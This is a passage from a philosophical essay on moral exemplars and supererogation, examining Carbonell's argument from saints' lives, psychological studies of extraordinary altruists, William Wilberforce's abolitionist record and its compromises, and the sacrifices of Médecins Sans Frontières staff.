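Carbonell asks what a woman who gives $100 a year to global health charities could learn from people like Tom and Farmer. She doesn't think everyone must adopt a dozen children, but she suggests two ways their example might affect this donor.

In the "cascading" version, it reaches her through other people. Farmer's life is useful evidence for a doctor in his field who is considering a move somewhere remote. That doctor's experience is useful to colleagues who might spend a two-week holiday working at a rural clinic, and so on down to the donor.

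Carbonell prefers a "high-to-low" version, in which the donor learns from the saint directly. Someone who gives $500 can teach her little, because she already knows what she could buy with $500. But she is surprised to learn from Tom that a far greater commitment need not ruin a person's life. She can then imagine gradually less demanding lives than Tom's until she reaches a sacrifice that is no longer unreasonable. She can also work upwards from her own gift. Compared with Farmer's life, $100 seems trivial, $1,000 might not be so bad and even $5,000 might be bearable. Carbonell compares this to hearing about people who run a thousand miles. A listener shouldn't conclude that she ought to do the same, but she may be able to run further than she thought.

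The remark about $500 is a problem for this version. If the donor already knows what giving $500 would involve, ignorance never excused her from giving it, so learning about a saint's life can't remove that excuse. At the other extreme, Carbonell thinks that a life like Tom's remains beyond duty even for people who have seen the film. So the argument can work only for sacrifices in between, where the donor doesn't know what she could bear, perhaps fostering one disabled child or living on half her salary for ten years.

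Carbonell could reply that comfortable people misjudge even familiar sacrifices. She describes a *New Yorker* cartoon in which the modern "saints" of New York put up with a slow modem or buy their shampoo in an ordinary drugstore. Watching Tom bathe Anthony does make a slow modem seem trivial. But such contrasts can also mislead. A gift of $5,000 looks small beside Farmer's, yet it takes as much out of the donor's budget as it did before she had heard of him. She would learn more from a woman with the same wage and number of children who gives $5,000 a year. That is a reason to think better of the cascading version than Carbonell does.

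### Whether ignorance cancels the duty or the blame

The knowledge condition is the most disputed part of the argument. Carbonell defends it with the example of parents in 1650 who smoked around their children. Nobody could have known that the smoke was harmful, so she thinks these parents had no duty to stop. She also imagines John, who gives to the charity his evidence favours. He doesn't know that it is in an unpublicised crisis and that another charity would have used his money better. It would be strange to say that he failed in his duty.

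Philosophers more often attach a knowledge condition to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes it as one of two usual conditions for praise or blame, along with having enough control over one's actions. On this view, the parents in 1650 may have had a duty not to smoke near their children, but also a perfect excuse. Carbonell illustrates the difference with a missed lunch date. Someone who stops on the way to help a badly injured stranger no longer has a duty to turn up, while someone who innocently forgets still has the duty but doesn't deserve blame. Carbonell thinks reasonable ignorance removes the duty, as the encounter with the stranger does, because in both cases it would be unreasonable to demand the act.

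The way people take advice suggests otherwise. Suppose a time traveller tells a father in 1650 that he mustn't smoke near his baby because the smoke is making her ill. He would probably feel that he had learned of a duty he already had, and wish someone had told him sooner. On Carbonell's view, he had no such duty until he had reason to believe the traveller, so her warning was false when she began to speak. Likewise, if a friend told the $100 donor that she ought to give more and then explained that others have managed it, the friend's claim would be false when she made it.

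John's case supports Carbonell's view, while the traveller's supports her critics'. Perhaps people sometimes use "duty" to mean what would be required given all the facts, and sometimes to mean what would be required given what a person could know. Carbonell points out that a weaker form of her argument holds even if her critics are right, because learning about saints would still make people blameworthy for things they previously had an excuse for.

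The difference matters to the donor, though. If ignorance removes only blame, Tom doesn't give her a new duty, but he may show her that she had one all along. In that case, she was doing wrong, though blamelessly, in all the years she gave $100.

### Avoiding the evidence

If learning about saints creates duties, people could avoid those duties by not reading biographies, and lending a friend a book about Farmer could burden the friend with new ones. Carbonell partly answers this objection, because her knowledge condition excuses only justified ignorance. A donor who turns off the film because she suspects it will make her feel obliged to do more doesn't have the excuse that a parent in 1650 had.

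Philosophers disagree about how to judge such a person. Goodrich describes "liberals", who don't blame culpably ignorant people for the wrongs they later commit unwittingly, and "conservatives", who blame them fully. Goodrich prefers a moderate view that they deserve at least some blame for those wrongs. On any of these views, the donor who turns off the film could still deserve blame for doing so.

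This answer creates another difficulty, because if it is enough that the evidence is easy to find, the donor has the duty even without seeing the film. People have been able to read about saints for centuries, so most of the rise in what duty requires would have happened long ago, and one more remarkable life would rarely make much difference.

New evidence matters most when people try a kind of sacrifice that nobody has tested before. Before surgeons had removed kidneys from many healthy people, for example, someone thinking of giving a kidney to a stranger would have had good reason to fear the operation. The experience of earlier donors has made that fear much less reasonable. But evidence that a sacrifice is safer doesn't always persuade people that it is a duty. *Ethical Issues in Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* reports that Italy's National Bioethics Committee still regards giving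 a kidney to a stranger as supererogatory, even though it considers the medical risk no higher than in other donations by living people.

### People who tried and gave up

Researchers have learned the risks of kidney donation by following many donors, including those who had complications. Lives like Tom's are known mostly through films and books, which rarely cover people who took on more than they could bear, such as a woman who adopted three disabled children, fell ill with exhaustion and had to send them back into care.

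Suppose a hundred people try to live as Tom does. Ten flourish, sixty stop after a year or two, and thirty do themselves lasting harm. A viewer who sees a film about one of the ten learns that such a life is possible, but not that an attempt is three times as likely to end in lasting harm as in flourishing. The film is enough to refute someone who says that nobody could live like that. But the third premise of Carbonell's argument concerns what the viewer could reasonably believe about her *own* sacrifice, and for that she needs to know how the other ninety fared.

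Admirers can also overlook the sacrifices an exemplar's family makes. Tom chose her life, but the daughter who helped her cook and clean for the household may have had less choice. Whatever the daughter gave up is another reason for a parent to hesitate before following Tom's example.

### How exemplars differ from other people

The argument also depends on saints being psychologically ordinary. If Tom has a rare gift for staying cheerful, her life is weak evidence about what the donor could bear. Psychologists have looked for such differences by interviewing exemplary people and comparing them with others.

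Colby and Damon (1994), in *Some Do Care*, chose their 23 American exemplars through a long process of consultation and nomination. The exemplars were not flawless. Jack Coleman, a former college president, had once entered rehab for a severe drinking problem, as Polat mentions in *I and Mine*. But they shared a positive and hopeful outlook, according to a review on Spirituality & Practice, *Some Do Care*. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how unusual this outlook was. Colby and Damon also chose exemplars partly for their tendency to inspire others, which may have favoured hopeful people.

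In 2007, Lawrence Walker and Jeremy Frimer studied fifty Canadians who had won national awards, half for risking their lives to save someone and half for long-term volunteering. They matched each winner with someone of similar background for comparison, gave everyone personality questionnaires and asked them to tell their life stories. *A Few Things Moral Exemplars Have Shown Me about Character* (Walker, 2016) reports that the winners differed from the comparison group on seven of fourteen measures, all of which came from the life stories.

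The winners also described hard times differently. They told 66 percent more stories in which something good came out of something bad, and 51 percent fewer in which something good was ruined. They mentioned almost three times as many people who had helped them early in life. Unusually many of the volunteers had lost a child, and they seemed to have found some meaning in the loss.

The interviews took place after the awards, which might have changed how the winners saw their lives. Walker argues that any such change should have appeared in the questionnaires, since he thinks people's descriptions of their own traits are easier to alter than the deeper themes of a life story. This isn't very convincing, because a medal for bravery gives a person a ready-made story in which something good came out of a terrible day.

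The finding is awkward for Carbonell's argument whichever came first. If exemplars habitually find the good in bad experiences, they may cope with sacrifice better than most people do. They may also remember it as less painful than it was, in which case even their honest accounts would be a poor guide to what sacrifice is like.

### Kidney donors and other altruists

Most of the more recent studies are of people who have given a kidney to a stranger. In 2014 Abigail Marsh and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 of these donors and 20 other people. The donors had a larger right amygdala on average, and it responded more strongly to frightened faces. Later studies compared how people's brains respond to their own suffering and to watching a stranger suffer. The two responses were more alike in donors than in other people.

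Questionnaires reveal fewer differences. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) compared 61 donors with 58 people of similar age, gender, race and education. The donors cared more about preventing harm and agreed more strongly that people should help those most in need, whoever they are. They were no more willing than the others to harm one person to help several. The researchers had also expected donors to value benevolence more and power and pleasure less, but they didn't. *New psychology research provides unique insight into the nature of extraordinary altruism* (Dolan, 2022) describes another study by Amormino's group, of 56 donors and 75 other people. The donors didn't report more empathy or religious feeling, but they were less inclined to believe that some people are purely evil.

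The largest comparison, *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023), tested 347 people who had made a rare sacrifice for others and 207 who hadn't. The altruists included 200 kidney donors, 132 of whom had given to strangers, as well as liver and bone marrow donors, 27 people with medals for heroic rescues, and 53 aid workers, some from Médecins Sans Frontières.

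Some of the participants also had to choose between keeping money and giving it to people at various social distances. The researchers described their choices with the formula

*v = V₀ / (1 + kN)*

where *v* is how much someone will give up for another person, *V₀* is the starting amount, *N* is the other person's place on a list of the hundred people closest to her, and *k* measures how quickly her generosity fades. Suppose *V₀* is $80. Someone with a *k* of 0.06 would give up about $75 for the first person on her list but only $11 for the hundredth, who is practically a stranger. Someone with a *k* of 0.02 would give up about $78 and $27. The two treat their closest friends almost alike and differ mainly in how they treat strangers. Aid workers, kidney donors and liver donors all had a lower *k* on average than the comparison group.

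Five of the six groups of altruists also scored higher on honesty-humility, a trait that includes unwillingness to exploit others. Kidney donors, rescuers and aid workers were less prone to "personal distress", or becoming upset on their own account in an emergency. But the altruists did not stand out for agreeableness, boldness or self-reported empathy. Their scores also overlapped a good deal with those of the comparison group. A statistical model using the most informative measures ranked a random altruist above a random member of the comparison group about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

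*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 65 people who had donated organs to strangers with 119 effective altruists, who try to give their money where it will do the most good, and 176 other people. Both groups of altruists extended moral concern to a wider range of people and animals than the comparison group did, and were more committed to helping impartially. The organ donors otherwise had fairly conventional values, and cared about their friends and family as much as the comparison group did. The effective altruists expressed less concern for friends and family than either other group, and were much more willing to accept harming a few people to benefit many. Law and colleagues still call both kinds of altruist "ordinary individuals", in contrast to famous civil rights leaders.

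Organ donors may be weaker evidence about lifelong sacrifice than Tom is. A donor has one operation and usually returns to normal life, while Tom had to go on caring for her children every day. Transplant programmes also select donors partly for their health, so their good recoveries don't show how an unscreened volunteer would fare.

### From "they could" to "you could"

The most consistent finding in these studies is that altruists care more than other people do about strangers. This does little to weaken the inference from what altruists could do to what someone else could do. A person who would rather keep her money than give it to a stranger can still give it, and Pybus was right that selfishness is a poor excuse for refusing to help. Lichtenberg (2010), in *Oughts and Cans*, rejects the view that morality's demands hold even if people can't live up to them. But her objection concerns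 inability, and most of what these psychologists measured is closer to wanting.

Calmness in emergencies and a habit of finding good in bad experiences affect what a sacrifice does to a person. Suppose two doctors spend a year in the same war zone. One stays calm and comes home well, while the other panics every time she hears shelling and comes home ill. The second doctor has lost more, even by a measure of sacrifice that ignores how people feel about their losses, because her health has suffered. Carbonell argues in *Differential Demands* that what morality requires of someone depends partly on her psychological constitution. That makes it harder to infer a nervous doctor's duty from a calm one's example.

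The inference would be stronger if altruists had become calm through practice, since other people might then do the same. That is plausible for aid workers but less so for kidney donors. Donors are also less prone to distress, even though a single operation gives them little practice in emergencies. Rhoads and colleagues tested the altruists only after they had acted, so they could not show whether the calm or the altruism came first. They estimate that finding out would require testing hundreds of thousands of people or more and following them for at least ten years, until a few did something extraordinary.

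The doctor in Leeds doesn't need to wait for that study. She knows how she has coped with bad nights in her own hospital, and a two-week placement at a remote clinic would teach her more about herself than reading another book about Farmer.

Money is a simpler case, since giving it doesn't require steady nerves. In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) report that the same effective altruists said they gave away an average of 15.6 percent of their income, compared with 10.5 percent for the organ donors and 3.7 percent for the comparison group. For a consultant on £110,000, 15.6 percent is about £17,000 a year, not far below the £20,000 that the Cullity-style limit required. The effective altruists' answers varied widely, and people may overstate how much they give. Even so, she would find it hard to claim that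 she couldn't bear to give away a tenth of her salary, though showing that she must would take a further argument.

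## William Wilberforce's record

The doctor in Leeds could copy almost exactly a donor who gives away a tenth of their salary. Wilberforce would be harder to copy, because he sat in Parliament and was friends with the prime minister.

Wilberforce's family made its fortune trading with the Baltic. He went straight from Cambridge to the House of Commons in 1780, aged 21, and four years later became an MP for Yorkshire, the largest county constituency in England. By then his close friend William Pitt was prime minister. In *William Wilberforce and the Ambiguities of Christian Antislavery*, the historian Coffey describes how a religious awakening in 1785 changed what Wilberforce wanted from politics. In 1787 he wrote in his journal that God had set him "two great objects": ending the slave trade and reforming the nation's morals.

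### From the first motion to emancipation

Wilberforce's campaign against the slave trade started badly. In 1788, shortly before he was to propose the first motion against it, he nearly died of a bowel disease, probably colitis, and Pitt had to raise the subject in the Commons instead. Wilberforce gave his own speech, which lasted three and a half hours, in May 1789. According to Brycchan Carey's short online biography, *William Wilberforce (1759-1833)*, the House then asked for more evidence and put the matter off until the next session. A select committee spent months hearing witnesses before an early election interrupted its work in June 1790.

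The Commons rejected abolition of the slave trade in 1791 by 163 votes to 88. A year later it agreed to end the trade gradually, but the Lords stalled, and alarm about the French Revolution made any reform look dangerous. In 1796 a bill failed by four votes. Wilberforce spoke on the subject almost every year, even in 1799, when he had no hope of winning and let it show, according to the Wilberforce Diaries Project's *Themes*, a set of essays by the scholars editing his diaries. Parliament banned the trade only in 1807, when the Commons passed the bill by 283 votes to 16.

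He then lobbied ministers and foreign visitors against other countries' slave trade, and pressed for a register of enslaved people in the colonies to expose illegal imports. Abolitionists did not found a society to end slavery itself until 1823, when he was in his sixties and often ill. UK Parliament's *Mr William Wilberforce* lists his last recorded contribution in the Commons, which concerned a petition from Carlow, Ireland, against slavery. He retired in 1825 and died in July 1833, while the Slavery Abolition Act was passing through Parliament.

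### What the campaign cost him

The campaign took up much of Wilberforce's life, but perhaps less than his admirers imagine. His diaries show that after 1807 he spent about as much time on his other interests as on the campaign.

His health never recovered from the illness of 1788, and he took opium for the pain until he died. Smith (2024), in *Dissimulation as an Editorial Strategy in the Life of William Wilberforce*, traces his daily dose from three or four grains in the 1790s to nine in 1803, twelve in 1810 and fifteen in 1826. He kept campaigning despite the disease, though there is no good reason to think the campaign caused it.

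Wilberforce also ended his life in financial trouble, but for reasons unconnected with abolition. Rix (2025), in *The son of one of the best men*, explains that Wilberforce's eldest son invested in a dairy farm that failed in 1830 with debts of £50,000. Wilberforce bailed him out and had to rent out his own house. He had been generous while he was rich, and his sons reported that before he married he gave at least a quarter of his income to charity, not far below the 30 percent of take-home pay that the Cullity-style limit required of the doctor in Leeds.

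Wilberforce never held ministerial office. He was close to the prime minister, Pitt, but there is no record that Pitt offered him a post, so this may not have been a sacrifice. In 1812 he gave up Yorkshire, one of the most prestigious seats in the Commons, for Bramber, a tiny borough whose seats his wife's cousin controlled. When he was considering the change, he listed his family as the main reason for leaving, especially his children's moral education. Paul Farmer, by contrast, saw less of his family so that he could treat more patients.

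His life is therefore better evidence of how long a person can persist than of how much they can give up. His ally Thomas Clarkson probably gave up more. Clarkson won a Cambridge essay prize in 1785 for arguing against slavery, then abandoned a career in the Church to fight the slave trade. He travelled the country questioning sailors and finding witnesses until exhaustion forced him to stop in 1794, and did not rejoin the campaign for about ten years.

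### Who else made it possible

Wilberforce knew how much he owed to other people. "How diligent Clarkson is: how they all shame me," he wrote in his diary. The Wilberforce Diaries Project's *People* notes that his sons Robert and Samuel left this out of their five-volume biography of 1838, along with every mention of Clarkson in the diaries after 1790. The sons presented Clarkson as a subordinate and eventually apologised to him. Biographers relied on their version for more than a century.

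Nine of the twelve men on the committee that launched the campaign in 1787 were Quakers. Several of Wilberforce's later allies were his evangelical neighbours in Clapham. One of them, the lawyer James Stephen, had lived in the Caribbean and devised the strategy that got the abolition acts of 1806 and 1807 through Parliament. Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions. Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom. The rebels who rose in 1791 in Saint-Domingue, the richest colony in the Americas, destroyed slavery there and founded Haiti. A large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped persuade MPs that slavery could not last.

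The historian Christopher Brown set out to write about British abolition without its traditional heroes. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that the evidence led him back to them, because movements "start with particular actors doing particular things". He thinks a movement against slavery was unlikely to arise, since slavery was profitable and most people took it for granted. During the American Revolution, each side accused the other of hypocrisy over slavery without intending to abolish it, and opposing slavery became a sign of virtue. After that, someone was likely to raise the issue, but a campaign to ban the British slave trade was not inevitable. Brown calls Clarkson essential to that campaign because he was the first to imagine a national public movement.

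Brown thinks success became far more likely once the movement existed, but that its timing depended on events that had little to do with slavery. Pitt's death in 1806 brought in a government that included several longstanding abolitionists. The Reform Act of 1832 gave more people the vote, and the new Parliament was much more open to emancipation. Brown also stresses that most Britons sacrificed nothing by signing a petition, because the slaves and plantations were overseas.

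Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that economic change drove both abolition and emancipation. If he was right, individuals would matter much less. Brown replies that Caribbean slavery was still profitable in many places, and that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave it up because it had stopped making money. He accepts that historians have more to learn about slavery's connection with the Industrial Revolution.

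On Brown's account, Wilberforce was easier to replace than Clarkson. Pitt had already stood in for him once, and Wilberforce agreed to lead the campaign only if nobody more suitable could be found. But a substitute would have had to keep going through some fifteen years of defeats, and few MPs had his combination of persistence, a county seat and easy access to the prime minister. Without him, the ban might have come a few years later. In peak years British ships carried about forty thousand captives across the Atlantic, so even a short delay would have done terrible harm.

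### Wilberforce's own answer

In *A Practical View*, a religious bestseller of 1797, Wilberforce explained what he thought people owed. As Coffey notes, the book compared the conventional religion of educated people with "real Christianity", by which Wilberforce meant the faith of the New Testament. He complained that respectable people treated religion as a kind of tax. They went to church, avoided scandal and gave something to the poor, then considered the rest of their time and money their own.

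Wilberforce thought many Christians had misunderstood what they owed. He argued that because Christ had redeemed them with his life, they belonged entirely to God and held their time, wealth and influence in trust. It wasn't enough, in his view, to be good-natured and harm nobody. He thought people with health, leisure and money had no right to be idle, because there was always someone to teach or some misery to relieve, and he remarked that ambitious and greedy people never run short of things to do.

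This follows the Protestant view that nobody can do more than duty requires, and it leaves no room for acts that Mill considered praiseworthy but not required. But it doesn't imply that everyone must live as Wilberforce did. While travelling in Europe in 1785, he complained in his diary that men "do not see that their duties increase with their fortunes". On this view, a rich MP owes more than a farm labourer. Anyone who doubts that people belong to God needs another argument that the rich owe more, and Scheffler's multiplier supplies one. If the same gift is a smaller sacrifice for a rich man, he is required to make it in more cases.

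Wilberforce also applied the idea that duties depend on a person's station in an uglier way. He wrote in the same book that religion teaches poor people to see their humble position as God's choice and to bear its hardships contentedly.

John Weidner, the Dutch rescuer, said that he had only done his duty, but Wilberforce often thought that he had done less than his. In the later 1810s he began to worry in his diary that he should have done more to reform slavery. Someone who believes that he owes God everything can never do more than his duty, so this worry is weak evidence that Wilberforce had failed in one, and the historical record provides stronger evidence.

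### What he tolerated

For most of his career Wilberforce tried to end the slave trade and make slavery less cruel, not to free people already enslaved. In 1807 he publicly denied that he intended emancipation, and the anti-slavery society founded in 1823 wanted it to come gradually. Coffey suggests that "the ameliorator" would be a more accurate title than "the emancipator". Williams called him "addicted to moderation, compromise and delay".

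His defenders can fairly reply that Parliament would probably have rejected a demand for immediate freedom in 1807, but this excuses him less in the 1820s. In 1824 Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester, published a pamphlet calling for immediate emancipation. Women also formed their own societies to campaign against slavery, but Wilberforce disapproved of these societies.

The most serious charge against Wilberforce concerns Sierra Leone, the West African colony he and his friends had helped found as a home for free black settlers. The Act of 1807 allowed officials to bind Africans freed from captured slave ships as "apprentices" for up to fourteen years. Stephen Tomkins, a biographer of Wilberforce, concluded from Colonial Office papers that this amounted to slavery, and that Wilberforce knew about it and helped to keep it quiet. *Was William Wilberforce Complicit in Slavery?*, an article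 in the religious magazine First Things, suggests that he tolerated a lesser evil for the sake of a greater good.

That may well be how he saw it, but the apprentices had to live with the compromise. He also couldn't claim ignorance. Thomas Perronet Thompson, a young governor who owed his post partly to Wilberforce, denounced the system as slavery and tried to end it, and the government recalled him in 1810. A few years later Robert Thorpe, the colony's former chief justice, attacked its administration in a pamphlet addressed to Wilberforce. Wilberforce called Thorpe a "vile demon" in his diary. Smith points out that the outburst was out of character and Wilberforce was grieving for two close friends, but it still shows how hard he found it to listen to criticism of the colony.

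His record in Britain was mixed too. In 1799 he proposed extending a ban on millwrights' unions to every trade. He supported the Corn Laws, which kept bread expensive, and in 1817 he sat on a secret committee that investigated and repressed working-class unrest. Williams complained that Wilberforce knew what happened in the hold of a slave ship but ignored the bottom of a mineshaft. But Hull Museums' *William Wilberforce the Man* records that in 1796 he helped found a society for improving the condition of the poor.

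Supporters of slavery had accused him of neglecting the poor at home long before Williams did, which is a reason to check the charge but not to dismiss it. Black abolitionists in the nineteenth century generally admired him, and Wilberforce University in Ohio, one of the first independent black colleges in the United States, is named after him. Many of these abolitionists knew slavery at first hand, so their admiration deserves weight in judging his campaign against it, but it is not evidence of how he treated English workers.

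### Admiring the campaign without the whole man

This record raises the question of whether Wilberforce himself can set a standard, or only some of his deeds. Benjamin Cohen Rossi discusses a similar problem for public monuments in "False Exemplars" (Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, 2020). He defines an exemplar as someone it is fitting to admire for embodying a value such as courage or justice. An "all-things-considered" exemplar deserves admiration for most of his traits or deeds, and a "qualified" exemplar for some but not most.

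Rossi worries that people turn the second kind into the first. Admiration for one trait tends to spread to others, and a statue on a high column does little to limit this spread. People also dislike mixed feelings about someone, so they avoid information that would spoil their admiration. When the person helped oppress a group, this makes the injustice harder to acknowledge and gives members of that group reason to doubt that others respect their rights.

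The biography by Wilberforce's sons shows how a book, like a statue, can create such an image. The sons mentioned his opium only briefly, claiming that he used it sparingly and had not needed to increase the dose in his last twenty years. They also concealed that he ate and drank too much the day before his great 1789 speech and arrived in London feeling ill. These weaknesses were harmless, and readers might have identified with him more easily had they known about them. More seriously, the sons left out all thirty diary entries about Prince Saunders, a black American abolitionist who worked with their father on schools for Haiti.

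Rossi's distinction is useful but hard to apply by counting acts. Most of what Wilberforce did was probably decent or harmless, since he spent much of his time answering letters and dining with friends. But if Tomkins is right, Wilberforce's tolerance of forced apprenticeship matters more than any number of kind letters.

Requiring a moral exemplar to be faultless would be too strict. In the same issue of the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, Robert Weston Siscoe argues that "virtuous" and "honest" work like "straight" rather than "long". Hair that is long for a baby may be short for an adult, but a slightly bent stick is never strictly straight, even beside one that is more bent. If he is right, it is strictly false to call Wilberforce virtuous, but the same is true of almost everyone. People can still learn from someone who is more virtuous than they are.

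However, a standard based only on single acts would miss what was best about Wilberforce. Other MPs made good speeches against the slave trade. He stands out because he kept bringing the subject back though Parliament rejected it year after year, and nobody can see that in one speech. The campaign is therefore a better thing to admire than a single act or the whole man. An admirer still has to decide which parts of it deserve copying, because his persistence and his excessive patience with ministers belonged to the same way of working.

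Philosophers disagree about whether to honour such people publicly. Stemplowska (2022), in *Salient Commemoration*, reports Helen Frowe's view that people who committed serious wrongs should not have statues, even if they also did great good. Berninger, in *Commemorating Public Figures*, thinks most or all of the people we currently honour are not fitting objects of admiration, but takes seriously the intuition that we should keep commemorating them. Teaching raises less of a problem than a statue, since a teacher can cover both the Act of 1807 and the apprentices of Sierra Leone in the same lesson.

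### Abolitionists as models today

Some recent writers hold up the abolitionists as models for people who want to change the world. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, cites them to argue that committed people can change a society's values. He wants his readers to do the same for future generations. *Moral Ambition* (2025), by the Dutch writer Rutger Bregman, presents Clarkson as a model for talented people whose jobs do little good. Bregman returned to the abolitionists in his 2025 Reith Lectures for the BBC.

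MacAskill keeps a picture of Benjamin Lay on his desk. Lay was a Quaker with dwarfism who saw slavery in Barbados and later used startling public stunts to shame Quakers who owned slaves. The historian Wyman-McCarthy writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that MacAskill draws the lesson that moral progress requires people to promote unpopular ideas even when others ridicule them.

This is true but incomplete, because people also ridicule bad ideas, and the cranks who endured ridicule for those are seldom commemorated. Brown also told 80,000 Hours that ideals were not enough to end slavery, because abolition had to seem useful to powerful people too. Lay's defiance helped to change opinion among Quakers, but getting a bill through the Commons took someone with social access to ministers.

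Like most historians today, Wyman-McCarthy agrees with MacAskill that abolition was not inevitable. But he notes that MacAskill stresses the activists' choices, while Brown stresses the unusual moment after Britain lost its American colonies. Wyman-McCarthy adds that recent research describes several overlapping movements, with black and white members, and asks whether MacAskill might learn more from how these movements worked than from why they began.

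For most readers Clarkson is a more useful model than Wilberforce, because he started without a fortune or a seat in Parliament. But he too needed a committee to organise the campaign and an MP to put his evidence before the Commons. If he had begun fifty years earlier, the same effort might have achieved very little.

Wilberforce's life shows that a rich and sociable politician could spend decades working for other people's freedom and still have friends and a family. It doesn't show that anyone who tried as hard could have done as much, or that people without his advantages must try. The doctor in Leeds lives in what used to be his constituency, but she has no vote in the Commons and has never met a prime minister. She has more in common with James Ramsay, a former ship's surgeon who worked as a clergyman and doctor on St Kitts, saw how planters treated enslaved people there, and came home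 to write about it. Brown credits Ramsay's books with shaping the whole debate. The doctor also sees things at work that MPs do not, and she could write about them.

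## The work of Médecins Sans Frontières doctors

The doctor in Leeds could write about what she sees without leaving home, but joining her former colleague at MSF would probably take her away for most of a year. MSF usually asks people on a first assignment to stay nine to twelve months, although surgeons and anaesthetists often go for only a few weeks or months.

She would also earn much less. According to MSF's *International Financial Report 2025* (2026), the charity spent €229.5 million on international staff in its medical programmes in 2025. That paid for 4,127 full-time posts, so each cost about €55,600, or £47,700. MSF's *2025 in figures* lists flights, insurance and accommodation among personnel costs, so the average salary was lower. A senior surgeon may earn more than the logisticians and administrators included in that average, but even the full £47,700 is less than half of the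 doctor's present £110,000.

Many MSF field staff go on only one mission. Valeska Korff and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Humanitarian Context Conditions and Individual Characteristics on Aid Worker Retention*, examined the records of nearly two thousand field staff at MSF's Dutch branch. Only 40 percent signed up for a second mission with that branch. Doctors were less likely to return than other staff, and so were people in a relationship, but the security situation at the first posting made no significant difference. Some of those who left may have gone to another branch or another charity. Even so, many MSF doctors seem to spend a year or less on this kind of work, whereas Paul Farmer spent decades on it.

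### Who the staff are

MSF hired locally for most of the posts in its programmes in 2025, although the familiar picture of an MSF doctor is of someone who flies in from a rich country. International staff filled only 9 percent of the posts, and many of them were not doctors or did not come from rich countries. In Afghanistan, MSF had 3,584 local posts and 132 international ones.

| | International staff | Local staff |
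|---|---|---|
| Full-time posts in MSF programmes, 2025 | 4,127 | 39,822 |
| Personnel cost per post | about €55,600 | about €14,400 |
| Aid workers killed in 2025, all agencies | 1 | 349 |

The gap in cost partly reflects flights for foreign staff, differences in living costs between countries, and the many guards, cleaners and drivers in local posts. It does not mean that MSF pays a local doctor a quarter of what it pays a foreign one for the same work.

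The death figures in the table come from the Aid Worker Security Database. Humanitarian Outcomes' *Aid Worker Security Report* (2026) counts 350 aid workers killed in 2025, the second-highest total on record. Of these, 186 died in Gaza. Another 322 aid workers were wounded, 235 were kidnapped, and 280 were detained or arrested by states. The International Rescue Committee notes that 349 of the 350 dead were national staff.

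If other agencies had the same mix of national and international staff as MSF, and everyone ran the same risk, about 33 of the dead would have been international staff, or about 15 excluding Gaza. Other agencies may have a different mix, and a single year may be unrepresentative, but such a large gap is hard to explain by these alone. Save the Children (2026) reports fewer attacks in the first part of 2026 than in the same period of any of the previous ten years, though national staff made up 98 percent of the victims.

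MSF lost at least nine people to violence in 2025. Israeli forces killed six in Gaza, and gunmen shot three in North Kivu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In February 2026 someone shot and killed Moses Chot Puok, a gateman at MSF's hospital in Lankien, South Sudan. Oz Arab Media's *MSF Mourns Long-Serving Gateman Shot Dead in Lankien, Jonglei State* (2026) quotes the charity as saying he had gone home because he thought he and his family would be safe there. In May an attacker shot a nurse named Bob, who had worked for MSF since 2011. MSF's *South Sudan* (2026), a tribute to him, records that he was travelling to rejoin his family.

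On 27 November 2026 an Israeli strike killed two staff at an MSF clinic in Gaza City. Reuters' *Israeli strike killed two staff outside Gaza clinic, MSF says* (2026) reports that 17 MSF staff have been killed in Gaza. Israel's military said that both men belonged to Hamas and that one commanded an artillery cell. MSF described them as unarmed watchmen. Al-Monitor's *Gaza strike kills two Doctors Without Borders staff Israel links to Hamas* (2026) quotes a relative of the man not accused of commanding the cell denying that he had any political or military ties.

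Totals for MSF staff deaths vary with which deaths they include. MSF's *Attacks on healthcare* (2026) states that 21 of its staff had died in attacks over the past decade. That figure covers only people who were on duty, so it is not directly comparable with the 15 deaths in Gaza alone by the end of 2025. Local staff also face danger when they go home.

### What local and international staff give up

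Local staff might seem to sacrifice less, since they would be in danger anyway. The nurse Hussein Alnajjar died in September 2025, five days after an Israeli air strike near his tent that, according to MSF, also injured his sister-in-law and nephew. He would presumably have been living in a tent whatever his job, so he did not take that risk for his patients. A job with MSF may also leave a family better off where there is little other paid work.

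This reasoning covers only the danger of living in Gaza. A nurse who travels to a clinic during a bombardment takes a further risk, and he leaves his children for the day when they may need him most. His mission also has no end date. The doctor from Leeds might find a year in Gaza terrifying, but she would still know that her family was safe and that she could return to her old life. She gives up more money and comfort and chooses a danger that he did not choose, but he may have far more to lose.

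In 2021 attackers in Ethiopia's Tigray region killed María Hernández, an emergency coordinator on MSF's international staff, and two of her colleagues. MSF named them as Yohannes Halefom Reda, the assistant coordinator, and Tedros Gebremariam Gebremichael, their driver. All three made the same journey, but the public's idea of an exemplar fits the coordinator much better than the driver.

MSF's charter treats its members as volunteers who understand the dangers and claim no compensation beyond what the association can afford. A surgeon with a job to return to can accept those terms fairly freely. It is harder to know how freely a gateman accepts them if he has a family to feed and no other employer nearby. That doubt is a reason to ask whether MSF does enough to protect him, but not to admire him less than the surgeon, since he too could have stayed at home on the days when the hospital was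 most likely to be attacked.

Local staff are also the closest real-life match for Annas's Hector, the decent man who keeps going when war reaches his own city. Admirers who notice only the foreign doctors may conclude that moral courage requires medical training and travel abroad. A gateman's example could mean more to a hospital porter in Leeds than a foreign doctor's would.

### When an optional job becomes a duty

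If the doctor may refuse very large sacrifices, she wrongs nobody in Lankien by not applying to work there. Once she is on the ward with a bleeding patient, she has to treat him. She accepted the post, so MSF did not send anyone else, and her colleagues planned their work around her. The patient may have no other doctor within a day's walk. These facts give him a claim on her that he did not have while she was in Leeds. She is now in the same position as Urmson's doctor who stays at his post during the plague.

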